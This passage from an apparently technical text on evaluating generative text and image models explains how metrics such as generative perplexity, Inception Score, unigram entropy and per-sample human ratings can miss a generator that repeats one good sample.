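At the other extreme, good text can be hard to predict because it is unusual. Veličković and colleagues cite earlier work in which sampling with some randomness produced better text than searching for the most probable continuation, even though the better text had a lower likelihood. Real texts also vary widely in how predictable they are. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the quarter of real passages that the judge predicted best, generative perplexity fell from 26.0 to 13.4, although the discarded passages were just as real. Photographs of crowded scenes similarly score worse under an image classifier despite being real. The sensible target for both text and images is therefore the value for real data, measured with the same judge and preprocessing. Preprocessing also affects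 the score for text, and doubling the spaces in real passages lowered their generative perplexity to 14.3.

Neither mean prediction entropy nor generative perplexity can detect a generator that produces one good sample over and over. Copies of a single image still get the worst possible Inception Score, because it includes marginal entropy, which measures variety across samples. Unigram entropy measures variety within each sample, so it does not correct generative perplexity in the same way, and copies of a single well-chosen passage can score better than real text on both measures.

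Human ratings have the same blind spot if people rate each sample separately. For any such rating $s(x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[s(x)]\le\max_x s(x)$$

and a generator that always produces the top-rated sample reaches the maximum. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare samples with each other, and looking for exact duplicates is not enough. Jiang and colleagues added a different number to the end of each copy in a set built from only 64 texts, and the rate of exact duplicates fell to zero.
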